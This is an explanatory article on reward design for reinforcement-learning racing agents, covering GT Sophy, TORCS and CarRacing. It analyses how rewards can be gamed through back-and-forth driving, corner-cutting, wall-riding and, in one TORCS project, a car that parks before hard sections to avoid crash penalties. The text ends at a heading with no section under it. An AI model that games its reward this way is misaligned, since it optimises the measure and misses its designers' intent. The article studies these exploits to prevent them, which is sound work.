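# Reward design against corner-cutting and wall-riding in racing game agents

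## What is a racing agent rewarded for, and what counts as an exploit?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Its designers choose what raises and lowers that reward. Researchers have trained such agents to drive simulated race cars since at least 1998, and racing suits the method because simulated crashes are harmless and human lap times give a standard to measure against. Racing also exposes a weakness in the method, because the agent learns whatever driving earns reward, and a reward meant to encourage fast, clean laps may be just as high, or higher, when the agent crosses the grass inside a bend or leans on a barrier where a human driver would brake.

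Much of the evidence comes from one agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), which Sony AI trained to play the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that GT Sophy lost a team event against four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch that October by 104 to 52.

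### One car, ten decisions a second

GT Sophy makes a decision every tenth of a second, each based on an observation, a list of numbers that includes the car's velocity and acceleration, the load on each tyre, the tyres' slip angles and the positions of nearby opponents. The observation also maps the road ahead with 60 points along each edge and along the centreline, covering roughly the next six seconds of travel. Two further signals indicate whether the car has touched a fixed barrier and whether the game classifies it as off course. The agent then outputs an action made up of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one that runs from full braking to full throttle.

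The agent's policy is a neural network that turns observations into actions. A reward follows every action, and a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Nobody programs a braking point or a racing line. GT Sophy learned to get round the track in a few hours and to beat 95% of the human players in a reference set within a day or two. It needed at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time, bringing the total to more than 45,000 hours of simulated driving.

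"In the long run" needs a definition. An agent that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to brake, because braking costs speed now and pays off later, when the car leaves the bend on the road. The quantity to maximise is therefore a sum over the future:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1, so rewards count slightly less with each step into the future.

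GT Sophy used a discount factor γ of 0.9896. At ten decisions a second, a reward keeps 90% of its value if it is one second away, half if it is 6.6 seconds away, and 35% if it is ten seconds away. The weights on all future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.9896), or about 96, the same total as counting the next 96 decisions in full and ignoring everything after them. This gives the agent an effective horizon of about 9.6 seconds, which is a little over 500 metres of road at 200 km/h.

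An earlier Gran Turismo agent, described in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020), had a shorter time horizon. It also made ten decisions a second during training, but its discount factors were 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for another, which by the same arithmetic give horizons of 5 and 5.6 seconds. With GT Sophy's setting, giving up one metre of progress now is worthwhile if it gains at least 2.8 metres ten seconds later. With a factor of 0.98, the later gain has to be at least 7.5 metres. Fuchs and colleagues point out that this short-term bias reduces the incentive to brake.

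### Why lap time makes a poor reward

The obvious reward for a racing agent is lap time, but the agent receives it only once per lap. On Lago Maggiore GP, one of the tracks where Sony AI tested GT Sophy, a good lap takes about 114 seconds, or some 1,145 decisions. A single number at the end gives almost no information about which decisions helped. Fuchs and colleagues call lap time "a very sparse reward signal" for this reason.

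A common fix is to give the agent a fixed penalty for every step, so that the fastest lap has the smallest total penalty. Wurman and colleagues tried this in an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system to measure its effect. In their chart of reward variants, the fixed-penalty agent takes more than 130 seconds a lap on Maggiore, against 114.47 seconds for the standard reward, with each figure averaged over five training runs. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, which reproduces the referees' reports and the replies to them, a referee quotes an earlier draft as saying that the fixed-penalty approach "did not learn to complete the track". The researchers replied that they had rewritten the section, and elsewhere in the same reply that they had raised the number of runs behind such comparisons to five. The two versions differ on whether the agent ever completed a lap,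 but in both it failed to learn a competitive one. This result covers one car on one track and does not prove that a fixed penalty must always fail.

Discounting is a likely explanation. Suppose the agent loses one point per step until it crosses the finish line. The discounted total is about −96.15 points both for a car starting a 114-second lap and for a car that will never finish, with a difference of less than a thousandth of a point. The car must be near the end of the lap before good driving changes the total enough for the critic to distinguish the effect from other variation in its data.

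### Three substitutes

Designers therefore reward something that correlates with a fast lap and that they can measure at every step, or at least very often. Three such rewards are common.

Both Gran Turismo agents used the progress reward. The software finds the point on the track's centreline nearest to the car (centreline projection) and measures how far round the track that point lies. The reward is the distance gained since the last decision. If the projected position moves from 1,200 metres to 1,205 metres, the agent earns 5. Without a discount, the rewards for one lap add up to the length of the lap however slowly the car drives it. The incentive to hurry comes from the fixed length of training episodes, which is 150 seconds for GT Sophy's basic scenarios, and from the discount, which makes early metres worth more than late ones. Fuchs and colleagues argue that maximising progress closely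 approximates minimising lap time as long as the discount factor is high enough.

Agents in TORCS, an open-source simulator, have often been rewarded for speed along the track direction. If the car moves forward at speed V and points at an angle θ away from the direction of the track, the reward is V cos θ, or about 47 at 50 metres per second and 20 degrees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) combines this term with a penalty for V sin θ, the speed across the track, and another for distance from the middle of the road. *Formula RL* (2021) uses the same terms but also tries measuring the angle and distance from a racing line taken from one of the simulator's own computer drivers, because the middle of the track is unlikely to be the best path. A term that helps keep the car on the road can also keep it off the fastest line. Speed along the track equals progress per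 second on a straight road, but the two differ in bends, where a car on the inside covers less ground than the centreline beside it.

The third substitute is a checkpoint or tile reward, which gives the agent a fixed amount for reaching a marked piece of track. It requires no projection or angles, but it doesn't reward the car's speed or its path between tiles unless the designer adds another term, usually a small penalty for each frame.

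None of the three contains the rules of racing, so designers add those separately as penalties. GT Sophy's full reward was a hand-tuned sum that included penalties for leaving the course, touching walls, letting the tyres slip and hitting other cars, as well as a bonus for overtaking.

### What the simulators report and punish

How much a designer has to add depends on the simulator, since some of them already punish bad driving and others hardly do.

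TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, is a free program in which users can race against computer-controlled cars or write their own drivers. Wymann, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2015), in *TORCS*, introduced it to AI researchers as a test bed after several research competitions had already used it. Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi (2013), in *Simulated Car Racing Championship*, list what a driver program could sense in one of these competitions. Nineteen range finders measured the distance to the track edge, up to 200 metres away. Another reading gave the car's position across the road, with 0 for the middle, 1 and −1 for the edges, and values beyond those for a car outside the track. The range finders were unreliable there. The program also received a running total of damage, which, according to *Formula RL*, grows with each wall hit in proportion to the impact.

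TORCS supplies no reward, so researchers write their own. It removes a car from the race if the damage gets too high or a lap takes too long, but Loiacono and colleagues recommend switching off damage and the lap-time limit for very long experiments. Their manual mentions no penalty for driving outside the track. With damage and the time limit off, only the simulation's physics and the reward constrain a learning agent.

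CarRacing is much simpler. It is part of Gymnasium, a widely used collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The agent sees a 96×96-pixel image of the car and road from above, with a few indicators for speed and steering along the bottom. The track is new in every episode. The built-in reward gives the agent points for its first visit to each tile of road and subtracts a small penalty every frame. Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the official documentation, describes no walls or damage. The episode ends with a large penalty if the car leaves the playfield, but the playfield extends far beyond the road. On a shorter trip off the road, the agent loses only time and perhaps some tiles.

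Gran Turismo Sport, which Polyphony Digital developed for the PlayStation 4, comes closest to real motor racing. Some track edges are walls and others are only lines on the ground. The game determines whether a car is off course, which Wurman and colleagues describe as having three or more tyres out of bounds, and forces a penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Collisions between cars are harder to judge because the agent receives a signal that contact has occurred but not whether anyone deserves a penalty, which human stewards decide in organised races. According to Nature's peer review file, the game can simulate tyre wear, but this option was off for GT Sophy's races, so a sliding car lost grip and time without wearing out its tyres.

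### An exploit or a fast line?

An exploit is behaviour that earns reward by breaking the rules or missing the designers' purpose. Bad driving alone is not an exploit. The fixed-cost agent on Maggiore drove poorly, but nothing suggests that its reward encouraged this; it had failed to learn. Strange driving is not an exploit either if it is legal and quick, and a designer who treated every surprise as a fault would train good racing lines away. Igor Fraga, a former Gran Turismo champion who raced against GT Sophy's recorded laps, remarked that the agent carried more speed into corners without losing any on the way out, on a line that human players had never realised was possible.

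In Gran Turismo, kerbs and some other paved areas outside the track edges often count as in bounds. A car can therefore often run over a kerb to straighten its path through a bend without breaking the track limits, even though this resembles corner-cutting. Because the edges on the agent's map did not match the limits that the game enforces, Wurman and colleagues used the game's own off-course rulings. The map did not mark the kerbs either, so GT Sophy could discover them only by driving on them. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes with approval how the car drifts through a run of left and right turns on the Dragon Trail Seaside track, using as much of the kerb as it can, but treats cutting corners as a loophole to close. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the game's version of the Le Mans track, an agent trained without an off-track penalty went faster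 by ignoring the track limits, which would have earned it 28 seconds of penalties in a race.

Gran Turismo has a rule book, but CarRacing has almost no rules, and a car that leaves the road and rejoins it further on breaks none of them as long as it stays inside the playfield. Whether that is an exploit depends on whether the designer wanted a lap of the road or simply a high score, and people can reasonably disagree. Similarly, bouncing off a barrier would be a legitimate technique in a game that allowed barrier contact and where the only goal was the shortest time.

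The most important exploits for racing agents are back-and-forth driving, corner-cutting and wall-riding. In back-and-forth driving, the car shuttles or circles over the same stretch of road and collects reward repeatedly, which may break no racing rule but defeats the point of a race. Corner-cutting means leaving the track limits to shorten or straighten the path through a bend. In wall-riding, the car uses contact with a solid barrier to turn or slow down, instead of steering and braking.

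## When does driving back and forth or in circles pay?

A car that drives forward and then reverses over the same road ends where it began. If this round trip increases the agent's total reward, it is a positive cycle, and the agent can repeat it for more reward until the episode ends. Driving back and forth is the better choice only if such a cycle exists and yields more reward than driving on.

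A full lap also returns the car to where it started, and the designer wants to reward that loop. The total reward should therefore be positive over a full lap in the racing direction, and zero or negative over any smaller loop.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

The clearest early case comes from outside racing. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and moving away without penalty on the other half.

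This is the researchers' own account of what their agent did, so it is good evidence that the exploit occurred, though it doesn't include the number of runs or reward totals. Later accounts are less reliable. For example, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes small circles near the goal, while in the original passage the bicycle circles its starting point.

The course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a forward step earns 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so each round trip between neighbouring positions gains 1 point. With no discount and no time limit, an agent that keeps moving back and forth can earn more than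 one that reaches the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A state is the whole situation of the car, including its position and speed, and a natural potential in racing is the distance the car has covered. When the car moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives the bonus

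F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential-based shaping term is the discount factor times the new potential, minus the old potential. A designer can add it to any reward without changing which policy is best.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. For a drive through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. Over a long drive only −Φ(s₀) remains, because discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set out this sum line by line and note that the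 γ in the bonus must equal the agent's discount factor.

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions keep the forward step at +2 but change the backward step to −4. A round trip now loses 2 points, the same as it would without a bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer doesn't know how actions change the state, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who have certain kinds of knowledge about those dynamics. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting, where the bonuses around any closed loop must sum to zero. A bonus that fails this test may still be harmless on a particular track, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

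The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero once an episode has ended. If the potential is minus the distance left to the finish, a crash that ends the episode with 3,000 metres to go raises the potential from −3,000 to 0 and earns the car about 3,000 points. Over the whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total with or without a crash, so crashing is not the best policy, but an agent early in training may not have learned that yet. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in a small grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled the number of deaths in early training.

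### Ten metres forward, ten metres back

Suppose a car covers 10 metres per decision and its agent uses a discount factor of 0.99. The car drives 10 metres forward from a point with potential zero, then 10 metres back. Three ways of rewarding this trip give very different results.

| Reward rule | 10 m forward | 10 m back | One round trip, discounted | Round trips for ever | Driving on for ever |
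|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain progress difference | +10 | −10 | +0.1 | about 5 | 1,000 |
| Exact potential form | +9.9 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward motion only | +10 | 0 | +10 | about 502 | 1,000 |

With the plain progress difference, a forward move earns 10 points, and reversing it one step later loses only 9.9 after discounting, so the round trip gains 0.1. This is technically a positive cycle, but repeating it forever earns only about 5 points, half the value of a single forward move.

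The exact potential form removes even that. The forward move earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9, and the reverse move loses 10, or 9.9 after discounting, so the two cancel. But driving on also earns a discounted total of zero. The bonus for each forward move starts at 9.9, falls by 0.1 with every further move and turns negative after about a kilometre. A pure potential bonus can guide an agent towards a goal that some other reward defines, but it cannot by itself give the agent an incentive to race.

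This explains why racing agents, whose main reward is progress, use the plain difference. It equals the exact potential form plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small extra reward at every step, proportional to how far the car has come. The extra reward encourages the agent to get further sooner. It also accounts for the shuttle's 0.1 points, which are 1% of the 10 metres, received once at the far end.

Bári (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, derives the same reward from how drivers compare two lines through a corner. They watch whether their time gap to a reference lap grows or shrinks. If the reference is a car moving along the centreline at constant speed, the change in that gap reduces to the progress made in each time step. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025), which trains an agent in TORCS, and *A Super-human Vision-based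 Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) both use the plain difference.

Driving back and forth becomes a problem when the reward counts forward motion but ignores backward motion. Each round trip then earns the full 10 points, and repeating it forever earns a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.99²), or about 502. A competent driver should still prefer to drive on, which earns 1,000 points.

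### Why a car that crashes might prefer to shuttle

Driving forward is worth 1,000 points only if the car never crashes. Suppose each forward decision has a probability p of causing a crash that ends the episode, while shuttling on a straight is safe. Driving forward is then worth 10/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)) points, which falls to 502 when p is 1%. An agent that crashes more than about once in 100 forward decisions does better by shuttling.

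Agents can easily be that clumsy early in training. Once such an agent discovers driving back and forth, it gets less practice at the bends it must master before driving on becomes worthwhile, so it may keep driving back and forth even with more training. A crash penalty makes this problem worse. With a penalty of 100 points per crash, the break-even point drops to about 0.8%.

Real cars are less suited to shuttling than the one in this example because they have to stop and change gear, and they reverse slowly. If shuttling earned only a quarter as much as crash-free driving, it would be the better choice only if the agent crashed in more than about 3% of its decisions. Under the plain progress difference, the shuttle's 5 points are less than a single forward move earns, so without a crash penalty, even a car certain to crash on its next move would do better to go forward.

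### How a positive cycle gets into a racing reward

**One-sided progress.** A designer might set negative progress to zero so that an agent isn't punished for every spin. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a general formula for the bonus the agent then collects around any closed loop, which is half the sum of the sizes of all the rises and falls in potential. In their grid world, a shuttle between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and can earn about 2.0 points if it goes on for ever. A run to the goal earns nearly the same total, with less than 1 point for arriving and about 1 point in bonuses on the way.

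They also trained agents with such a non-potential bonus, and none of the 20 runs learned the task. That failure doesn't show that the agents were driving back and forth for reward. Even when an agent does go in circles, this doesn't prove that it gains reward by doing so. In the same experiments, some agents with a narrow field of view and an exact potential bonus got stuck in loops and never learned, although looping brought them no advantage. Adding a constant to the potential did not fix the problem.

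If a reward counts only forward progress, the remedy is to penalize the agent as much for losing ground as it is rewarded for gaining it. GT Sophy's passing bonus applies the same principle to ground gained or lost against opponents.

Driving back and forth can earn more reward than driving on when a checkpoint gives points every time the car crosses it. If checkpoints stand 100 metres apart and each gives 10 points per forward crossing, a car covering 10 metres per decision scores once every ten decisions. A car shuttling across a single checkpoint scores every two decisions, roughly five times as often. This is worse than one-sided progress, because shuttling earns more than driving on even for an agent that never crashes. If backward crossings also score, the reward for shuttling doubles.

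*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* repeats a similar example from Ng and colleagues, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Each touch earned a reward, so the robot had no incentive to move the ball anywhere.

Designers can reward each checkpoint only once, as CarRacing does with its tiles. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), which concerns street navigation, gives early rewards near the goal only once per location and only while the distance to the goal is falling. The stated purpose is to stop the agent from harvesting rewards around the goal. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (2022) instead penalizes racing agents for passing an earlier checkpoint again. A car that reverses to repeat a stretch of track then loses reward on the way back, and whether that is enough to deter it depends on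 the size of the penalty.

**A distance counter can jump at the finish line.** On a 5,000-metre lap, the projected position runs from 0 to 5,000 and then starts again at 0. A car that crosses the line from 4,995 to 5 has gained 10 metres, but a program that subtracts the old position from the new one records a loss of 4,990. If the car drives back across the line from 5 to 4,995, the program records its loss of 10 metres as a gain of 4,990.

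With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that shuttles back and forth across the line, reversing first, gains 49.9 points per round trip, for a discounted total of about 2,500 points if it continues forever. Reversing across the line once and then parking earns more, 4,990 points, while racing earns less than 1,000. A car that starts on a grid just behind the line is better off staying still, because it would lose almost 5,000 points in its first few metres.

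The repair is to add 5,000 to the difference when it is below −2,500 and subtract 5,000 when it is above 2,500. Crossing the line then counts as 10 metres in either direction, and a full lap adds up to 5,000. Setting every negative reward to zero would not fix the error. It removes the false loss at the end of each lap, but the agent still gains points for reversing over the line and no longer loses them when it drives forward again. Each round trip then earns 4,990 points, for a total of about 250,000. All of these figures describe a hypothetical programming error, not a documented agent.

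If the reward is the car's speed, driving in a circle earns as much as racing at the same speed. It may earn more, because a car circling on wide tarmac never has to brake for a hairpin. The V cos θ reward common in TORCS prevents this, since a car circling steadily on a straight stretch of road loses as much on one half of the circle as it earns on the other. V must be negative in reverse gear, however. If V is always positive and θ is the direction in which the car points, a car reversing down the track with its nose facing forward earns full reward.

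*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives each car 0.01 points per checkpoint, 0.1 for a lap, a further 0.7 for a best lap and −1 for hitting a wall. On all other steps, the car earns 0.01 times its velocity, with no term for its direction along the track, so it could earn this reward by driving in circles. As the formula is printed, a car with a velocity above 1 earns less on the step when it passes a checkpoint than on the steps around it. The formula is not evidence that any car circled. The agents also learned by imitating demonstrations, which would discourage circling, and the best-lap reward favoured real laps.

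### Has anyone seen it in a racing game?

Searches of the research literature found no published study of TORCS, CarRacing or Gran Turismo that records a car exploiting its reward by driving back and forth. One may still exist, particularly for CarRacing, which the searches barely covered. The arithmetic shows that a car would gain from driving this way under some reward functions, but not that any car has done it.

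In another common example, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a marked line reportedly learned to zigzag backwards along it rather than follow it to the end. That would be the simplest kind of positive cycle, since the robot was rewarded for being on the line but not for moving forward along it. The original paper is Vamplew (2004), *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*. Its abstract confirms that a real Mindstorms robot learned on board using the Sarsa algorithm, and that its two tasks produced different results, but does not mention the zigzag. The story is plausible, but without the paper's own description of the behaviour, it is a retelling and therefore weaker evidence than Randløv and Alstrøm's first-hand account of the bicycle.

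Hobby projects add little evidence. *Initial Training in Mode 2 w/ Control2*, an online log of an agent learning to play Gran Turismo, describes a reward based on the number of track points the agent passed, minus a small amount at every step. According to the comments in one version of the code, the deduction was 0.02 for going slowly backwards and 0.05 otherwise. The author remarks that the 0.02 should have been higher. If those comments are right, the deduction was smaller when the agent crept backwards, although the progress term could still count against it. A second version of the code labels the two cases differently, so it isn't certain which behaviour each deduction was meant to discourage.

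That second version also sets the first reward of an episode to zero in case the car doesn't start at point 0. Otherwise, the agent could receive credit for track it had never driven, an error similar to the finish-line one. According to the log, the car zigzagged and spun early in training, then mostly managed to drive straight. The log contains no description of the car driving back and forth for reward, and an agent that hasn't learned to steer would be expected to zigzag.

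Published racing studies do include precautions. *MADRaS* (2020), a paper on a multi-agent driving simulator, describes a fixed penalty of 1 point if the car turns backwards. Bári's TORCS agent receives a penalty when an episode ends because the car has turned back, moved backwards along the track or made too little progress within a set time. Ending the episode is a stronger measure than a penalty alone, because the car can't then drive forward and collect the same reward again. Bári says the rule is meant to make training more robust, though, and doesn't present it as a response to an exploit. Stopping the episode would make sense even without an exploit, because a car facing the wrong way wastes training time.

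## What did agents in TORCS and CarRacing learn from speed and tile rewards?

The best-known early TORCS agents earned reward for speed along the track, V cos θ, rather than for distance covered. Under this reward, a car that crosses the grass inside a bend gets no credit for the centreline it skips, and gains only if the straighter path lets it go faster. The formula also has no term for the edge of the road, so at equal speed a car on the grass earns as much as a car on the tarmac. Only the simulator's physics, an added penalty or a rule that ends the episode can keep the car on the road.

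### Speed along the track

In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) used TORCS as one test of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning method for actions that vary smoothly, such as steering and braking. At each step, their agent received a reward equal to its speed along the track, and it lost 1 point for a collision. An episode ended if the car made no progress for 500 frames.

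"Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning" reports results for five TORCS agents trained on sensor readings and five trained on images. In both groups, some agents learned to complete a circuit, while others learned nothing sensible. With sensor readings, the average score was −393 and the best was 1,840. If the average includes that best score, the other four agents averaged about −950. A negative total means that the car lost more reward through collisions or backward motion than it gained by going forward, but the paper doesn't describe what the failed cars did. These scores are good evidence that learning was unreliable, but not that any agent exploited the reward.

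In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih and colleagues trained agents from screen images and rewarded them in proportion to their speed along the centre of the track. They mention no collision penalty. Their best method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), runs many copies of the agent in parallel and pools what they learn. After about 12 hours of training, it reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score, with a slow car and a fast one, with and without opponents.

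That result looks much better than the earlier one, but the two are hard to compare. The A3C curves average the best five of 50 runs, each with a different learning rate, so they don't show how often training failed. The score is also presumably the total reward. If so, it shows that the car went fast in the right direction, but not how often it ran over the grass or touched a barrier.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Safety Based Control for Autonomous Driving* (2016) also rewards speed along the track and states that an agent training without opponents needs no negative rewards. After several hours of training, the agent could drive alone, and its policy also worked on other tracks. The claim about negative rewards is plausible because a car that crashes loses speed and therefore reward. But this loss deters the agent from leaving the road only where doing so slows the car down.

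### A penalty for leaving the middle

In *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, the developer yanpanlau (2016) rebuilt the DDPG agent and found that training with the original reward was unstable. yanpanlau attributes this to the throttle, because the agent accelerates as hard as it can, hits the edge of the track, and ends the episode before it learns anything else. This too was a failure to learn, because an agent that stayed on the road would have earned more reward.

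The remedy was a reward with the two penalties described earlier, for speed across the track and for distance from the middle of the road. The accompanying code, *DDPG Keras Torcs*, gives it as

V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|p|

where p is the simulator's reading of the car's position across the road, ±1 at the edges. At 100 km/h the two rewards compare as follows.

| Position and heading | Speed along the track only | With both extra terms |
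|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road, pointing straight | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, pointing 20° off | 94 | 60 |
| Halfway to the edge, pointing straight | 100 | 50 |
| Halfway to the edge, pointing 20° off | 94 | 10 |
| On the edge, pointing straight | 100 | 0 |
| Outside the road (p = 1.5), pointing straight | 100 | −50 |

The agent now loses reward at every step it spends crossing the grass or following a racing line that swings wide. A car four-fifths of the way from the middle of the track to the edge has to travel five times as fast as a car in the middle to earn the same reward.

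According to yanpanlau, the new reward greatly improved stability and learning time, and the agent learned a reasonable policy on a simple track in about 200 episodes. The post doesn't compare repeated runs, so this is a developer's observation rather than an ablation. In an update two weeks later, the developer reported, with a video as evidence, that the centre term was unnecessary because the agent could learn to find the apexes of turns without it. An apex is the point where a racing line comes closest to the inside of a turn. Researchers still kept using rewards with the same three aims, for example in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

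When the car's damage increases, the code replaces that step's reward with −1, which has odd effects that the prose description doesn't make clear. A car that hits something on the road at 100 km/h gets −1 instead of a speed reward of about 100. Off the road, where the same car would get −50, a collision raises its reward to −1.

The centre penalty also becomes a bonus when the car reverses outside the road, because V is then negative. At 20 km/h in reverse with p at 1.5, the car would earn 10 points a step. The agent can't earn these points under its own power, because the program changes gear automatically and never selects reverse.

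Braking was harder to teach than steering. According to yanpanlau, the agent rarely braked because braking immediately reduced its reward. The code's discount factor of 0.99 probably made this worse. At about 50 steps a second, the rate given in a code comment, the effective horizon is only two seconds. A reward five seconds away is discounted to 8% of its value, compared with 59% for GT Sophy.

Random exploration caused a further problem, because an agent that applied the brake and throttle at once often stood still and earned nothing. The developer then applied the brake in only 10% of exploratory steps. A video of the result showed the car accelerating hard on the straights and braking before turns. The reward had not changed, so at least part of the reluctance to brake came from how the agent explored.

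### What an agent learns when episodes end early

Ending an episode punishes an agent even if the designer sets no penalty for it. The critic learns to value an action at its immediate reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of what follows, except at the last step of an episode, where it counts only the immediate reward. A car earning 100 points a step therefore loses about 10,000 points of discounted future reward when the episode ends.

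*DDPG Keras Torcs* contains three such rules, two of them switched off in the published version:

- If the car leaves the track, the episode ends with a reward of −200 (switched off).
- If, after the first 100 steps, the reward for progress falls below 5 km/h, the episode ends (switched off).
- If the car faces backwards, the episode ends.

With the first rule active, the 200-point penalty would hardly matter beside the 10,000 points of lost future reward, and the agent would learn to avoid leaving the road at all. This removes any gain from crossing the grass, but the agent also never practises getting back onto the road. Without the rule, an agent can learn to recover, but it can also learn that it can drive on the grass.

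The other two rules mainly save training time. The rule against facing backwards also limits back-and-forth driving, but it doesn't apply to a car that reverses while facing forward.

Ending the episode is meant as a punishment, but it benefits an agent whose expected reward from driving on is negative. Under the three-term reward, a car rolling along outside the road loses points at every step, and it can stop the losses by halting or by spinning until it faces backwards, which ends the episode. The strength of this incentive depends on how badly the agent drives and how many points it loses in a crash.

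### Parking on the Corkscrew

*TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, a self-published project report by choeyunbeom, describes an agent that found such a way out. choeyunbeom trained it on a 3,600-metre TORCS track with soft actor-critic, a method related to DDPG that also encourages varied actions. The figures are the author's own, and choeyunbeom changed several things at a time, so the report is better evidence for what the cars did than for why they did it.

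At first every car that reached an S-curve about 2,400 metres into the lap crashed there. The cars approached at more than 180 km/h, barely braked and turned the wheel fully only once they were in the bend. The author blames a perverse incentive, since a car had collected about 2,000 points for speed by then and kept 1,500 after the flat 500-point penalty for crashing.

That sum doesn't show that crashing was the best choice, because a full lap at the same rate would have earned 3,000 points with no penalty. But the penalty was the same at any speed, so it gave an agent that was going to crash anyway no incentive to slow down first, and an agent that had never got through the bend had no experience of what lay beyond it. The 2,000 points also don't match the report's code, which awards 0.1 points per unit of distance. If that means per metre gained, 2,400 metres are worth 240 points and the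 crash leaves the car with −260.

The author then set the crash penalty at 200 points plus a tenth of the distance in metres, and doubled the bonuses for getting beyond 2,000 metres. The best distance rose to 3,311 metres, and about 35% of cars got through the S-curve. The new penalty was lower than the old one for any crash short of 3,000 metres (at 2,400 metres it fell from 500 to 440), although the report later describes the change as an increase. The larger bonuses or the extra training may explain the improvement just as well as the new penalty.

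After this change, the agent began to park. It would drive normally for one or two kilometres, then slow almost to a standstill before a difficult section and wait. The program ended an episode after the car had spent 150 steps, or three seconds, below 1 km/h, and deducted 10 points. By stopping at 2,400 metres, the agent lost 10 points and avoided a possible loss of 440. Now 62% of episodes ended with the car stopped and 38% ended in crashes.

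Whether stopping was the better choice depends on the car's chance of finishing. At 0.1 points per metre, the remaining 1,200 metres are worth 120 points. If the car either finishes or crashes at once, and bonuses and discounting are left out, driving on is worthwhile only when

120p − 440(1 − p) > −10

where p is the chance of finishing. That requires p to be above 77%. Using the author's figure of 2,000 points for the first 2,400 metres, the rest of the lap is worth 1,000 points and the threshold falls to 30%. Cars that got through the S-curve about a third of the time, and then still had to finish the lap, had good reason to stop in either case.

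Stopping would have been slightly more attractive under the old penalty of 500 points, so the new penalty alone cannot explain why parking appeared when it did. Another possible cause is a line in the code that adds a bonus of 100 points whenever the distance exceeds 2,000 metres. If the program ran that line at every step, a car waiting beyond that mark would have earned 15,000 points during its three seconds. However, the text describes these bonuses as milestones, so the printed code may be simplified.

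To stop the parking, the author ended the episode as soon as the speed fell below 20 km/h. The results changed as follows.

| Measure | With the three-second wait | With immediate ending |
|---|---|---|
| Steps below 5 km/h | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| Episodes that ended because the car was too slow | 62% | 18% |
| Average speed | 45 km/h | 82 km/h |

Part of this improvement follows from the rule itself, because a car can't spend much time below 5 km/h if its episode ends when it slows to 20 km/h. The fall from 62% to 18% is more convincing, since the higher minimum speed should have ended more episodes. The penalty for slowing down was still only 10 points, though, so the agent could still escape an episode with a small loss. The author's latest reward also counted speed only above 30 km/h, which gave the agent another reason to keep moving.

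The first completed laps came after this change. Over the whole project, 37 of 4,349 episodes (0.85%) reached the finish. That figure includes all the early training, so it doesn't measure how well the final agent drove. Of the 147 episodes that got past 3,000 metres, a quarter finished the lap. Further distance bonuses slightly improved results in the middle of the track but brought no more completed laps.

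choeyunbeom also trained an agent with a different method, proximal policy optimization. It had reached 1,400 metres when the author resumed its training with the speed reward multiplied by 2.5. Within 100 episodes its best distance had dropped to 400 metres, and it was hitting walls at full speed. The author blames both the heavier speed reward and a learning rate that was too high. No run separates the two.

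### Three hundred tiles in CarRacing

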